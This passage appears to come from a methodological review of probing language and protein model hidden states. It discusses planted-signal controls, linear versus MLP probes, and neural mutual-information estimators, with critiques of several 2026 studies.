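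A null result is also stronger if the MLP fails on the real labels at every width and random seed tried, but succeeds on the planted target with the same settings.

The planted runs also give an upper limit on the signal's size. Suppose the MLP's R² on the real target is −0.004. The researcher plants signals of increasing size r and finds the smallest r for which only 5% of runs score −0.004 or lower. If that happens at r = 0.06, she can report that a signal like the planted one probably accounts for less than 6% of the variance. Readers can then judge whether 6% would matter, which they couldn't do if she reported only that "the MLP probe was not significant".

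### Spatial relations in CLIP

In their main experiment, Garg and Shani tested whether CLIP's text encoder keeps information about relations such as "on" and "beneath". They wrote captions of up to five sentences from descriptions of images, changed one relation in each, and trained probes on 1,196 original captions to predict the relation from 16 options. The score is the share of 242 edited test captions for which the probe predicts the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected from guessing. The table shows scores at the caption's final token in the last layer, next to those for a matching experiment with colours.

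| Input to the probe | Linear, relation | MLP, relation | Linear, colour | MLP, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| CLIP, last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

Garg and Shani conclude that the final token loses the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly, though they acknowledge that a linear probe's failure cannot rule out a nonlinear code. The relation is still faintly readable, since the linear score has a confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.107. If the injectivity result also covers CLIP's text encoder, which is a causal transformer too, the final token still determines the whole caption.

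The colour scores are a positive control because they show that the procedure can detect an edited word in the last layer. The word counts are also a positive control, but the MLP does poorly on them. They contain the new relation almost explicitly, yet it scores only 0.218, well below the linear probe. With about 1,200 captions, some of them held out for early stopping, this MLP is a weak detector and could easily miss a nonlinear code.

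The best evidence in the paper's favour comes from layer 2, where the MLP recovered far more information about the relation than the linear probe did. The MLP can therefore detect at least some information that the linear probe misses. By layer 10 its score had fallen to 0.053, so whatever form of the information it could decode in the early layers is much harder for it to decode later.

Caption length explains part of the loss. When the input was only the edited sentence, the linear score at the final token rose to 0.487, compared with 0.938 for word counts. The hidden state of the relation word scored 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes: after five sentences, the final token holds the relation in a form that these probes can barely decode with this much data.

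### Contradiction signals in late layers

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that fail to detect contradictions. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 16,384 pairs of statements to classify by whether the first implied or contradicted the second. It missed all 4,957 contradictions, including pairs such as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

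Yuan and Vlachos then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer was right. A linear probe was wrong 0.75% of the time in early layers and 86.1% of the time in late ones. An MLP was wrong 83.4% of the time in late layers, and they concluded from this that the information could not be recovered nonlinearly either.

An error rate of 86% is poor evidence of absence, because a probe with no information should do about as well as guessing. The model was right on about 70% of the pairs. If the probe's test set had a similar mix of right and wrong answers, a probe that always gave the same prediction would be wrong about 30% or 70% of the time. The predictions of a probe that is wrong 86% of the time must depend on the hidden states, and reversing them all would cut the error to 13.9%.

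The late-layer score probably came from a probe trained on early layers, which would explain the high error. A direction can change its meaning from one layer to another, so such a score measures whether a decision rule transfers between layers. Yuan and Vlachos discuss this possibility and describe the pattern as a shift between layers. However, in an appendix they describe the MLP as trained on late layers. That would make its 83.4% error harder to explain, because an ordinary probe with nothing to learn would not be wrong so consistently.

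The target is also a problem, because the model was right on nearly every implication and wrong on every contradiction. Predicting its success is therefore almost the same as telling the two kinds of pair apart. Implications and contradictions come from different sentence templates, so a probe could do well by detecting that a name occurs twice. A proper test of absence would train and test both probes within the same late layer and compare them with a shuffled-label baseline and a baseline that uses only the text.

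### Predicting success in GPT-OSS

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probed language models just before they began to answer mathematics problems, to predict whether the most common of five sampled answers would be right. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, where an MLP probe reached 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present but less linearly separable.

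The figures of 0.64 and 0.76 are averages over three sets of problems:

| Problems | Test problems | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The linear probe did better on both large sets, so the MLP's advantage comes entirely from AIME. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, so the AUROC of 0.858 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A random ranking would score at least that high about 6% of the time, which makes this weak evidence for a nonlinear signal.

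Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct, using problems from another competition. At high effort, the MLP's rank correlation with the true share was 0.11, and the linear probe's was 0.40. They suggest that the signal may have become less accessible. But an MLP that scores below a linear probe has a fitting problem, and with 640 training examples for 256 hidden units, overfitting is a likely cause.

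The paper's positive control helps to explain the result. On the same problems, the MLP predicted how difficult humans found each one with a correlation of 0.80, close to the linear probe's 0.83. So 640 examples were enough to detect a strong signal but apparently not a weaker one. A positive control needs to be about as hard to detect as the target, because an easier one makes the probe look more sensitive than it is.

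Even the linear probe's decline may be mostly due to noise in the measured success rate rather than a change in the hidden states. That rate is estimated from only five samples per problem, and as the model solves more problems, noise can account for a larger share of the remaining variation, which lowers the best score any probe could reach. Sampling more answers per problem would reduce this noise and show how much of the decline persists.

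### Estimating mutual information directly

A researcher might hope to avoid these difficulties by estimating mutual information itself. Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to give higher values T to matched pairs of hidden state and target than to mismatched ones. For any critic,

$$I(H;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[e^{T}]$$

The right-hand side reaches the true value only for the best possible critic. A poorly trained critic gives an estimate that is too low, just as a bad probe does.

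Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested such estimators with planted signals. They generated vectors with 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates, matching the sizes of two protein language models, and shifted each vector along one fixed direction according to the target. With 7,352 training examples, three estimators recovered only 10–14% of the true information for a signal of 0.35 nats and 20–29% for one of 0.59 nats. The estimates were stable across seeds, so comparing seeds did not reveal the underestimation.

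A critic that received only the projection onto the correct direction recovered 93.3% of the stronger signal in the larger space and 98.7% in the smaller one, so the information was there even though the other critics could not extract it. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note that this control both reveals the direction and reduces the input to one dimension, so it doesn't show which of the two helped.

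The more general method would have missed most of the planted signal, even though the signal was linear and a very simple linear probe could find it. Such a probe weights each coordinate by its covariance with the target in the training data, then rescales its predictions. On the stronger signal in the larger space, its expected R² is roughly 0.63 out of a possible 0.69, which corresponds to about 85% of the mutual information.

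Critics' estimates can also be hard to reproduce. For one layer, one set of mutation sites and one seed, the same code gave an estimate of −0.064 nats on a machine with a V100 graphics processor and 0.623 nats on one with an H100. Someone who saw only the first estimate could conclude that the information was absent, even though the second looks like a strong signal. This was a single case, and the machines also differed in other ways.

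Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built their null by pairing every target with an example other than its own. An ordinary shuffle leaves one target in place on average, which makes no practical difference with thousands of examples but could in a very small data set. The ordinary shuffle is safer for p-values, because the argument that (b + 1)/(m + 1) is exact requires the original order to be a possible draw, and their pairing excludes it.

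They also fitted ridge regressions to real hidden states from three protein models. The regressions used the interaction part of the hidden states to predict how mutations at two, three or four sites of a protein interact, beyond what fewer sites explain. In all three models, R² at the embedding layer was −0.0015 for two sites, −0.0009 for three and −0.0000 for four. Probes that always predicted the training mean would give the same result.

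This absence is believable for two reasons. An embedding layer looks up each amino acid separately, so its output should contain no interaction information for the probe to read. The same kind of probe also succeeds on the same target once the model has combined information across sites. In the later layers of ESM-2, one of the three models, R² averaged 0.96 for two sites, 0.91 for three and 0.82 for four.
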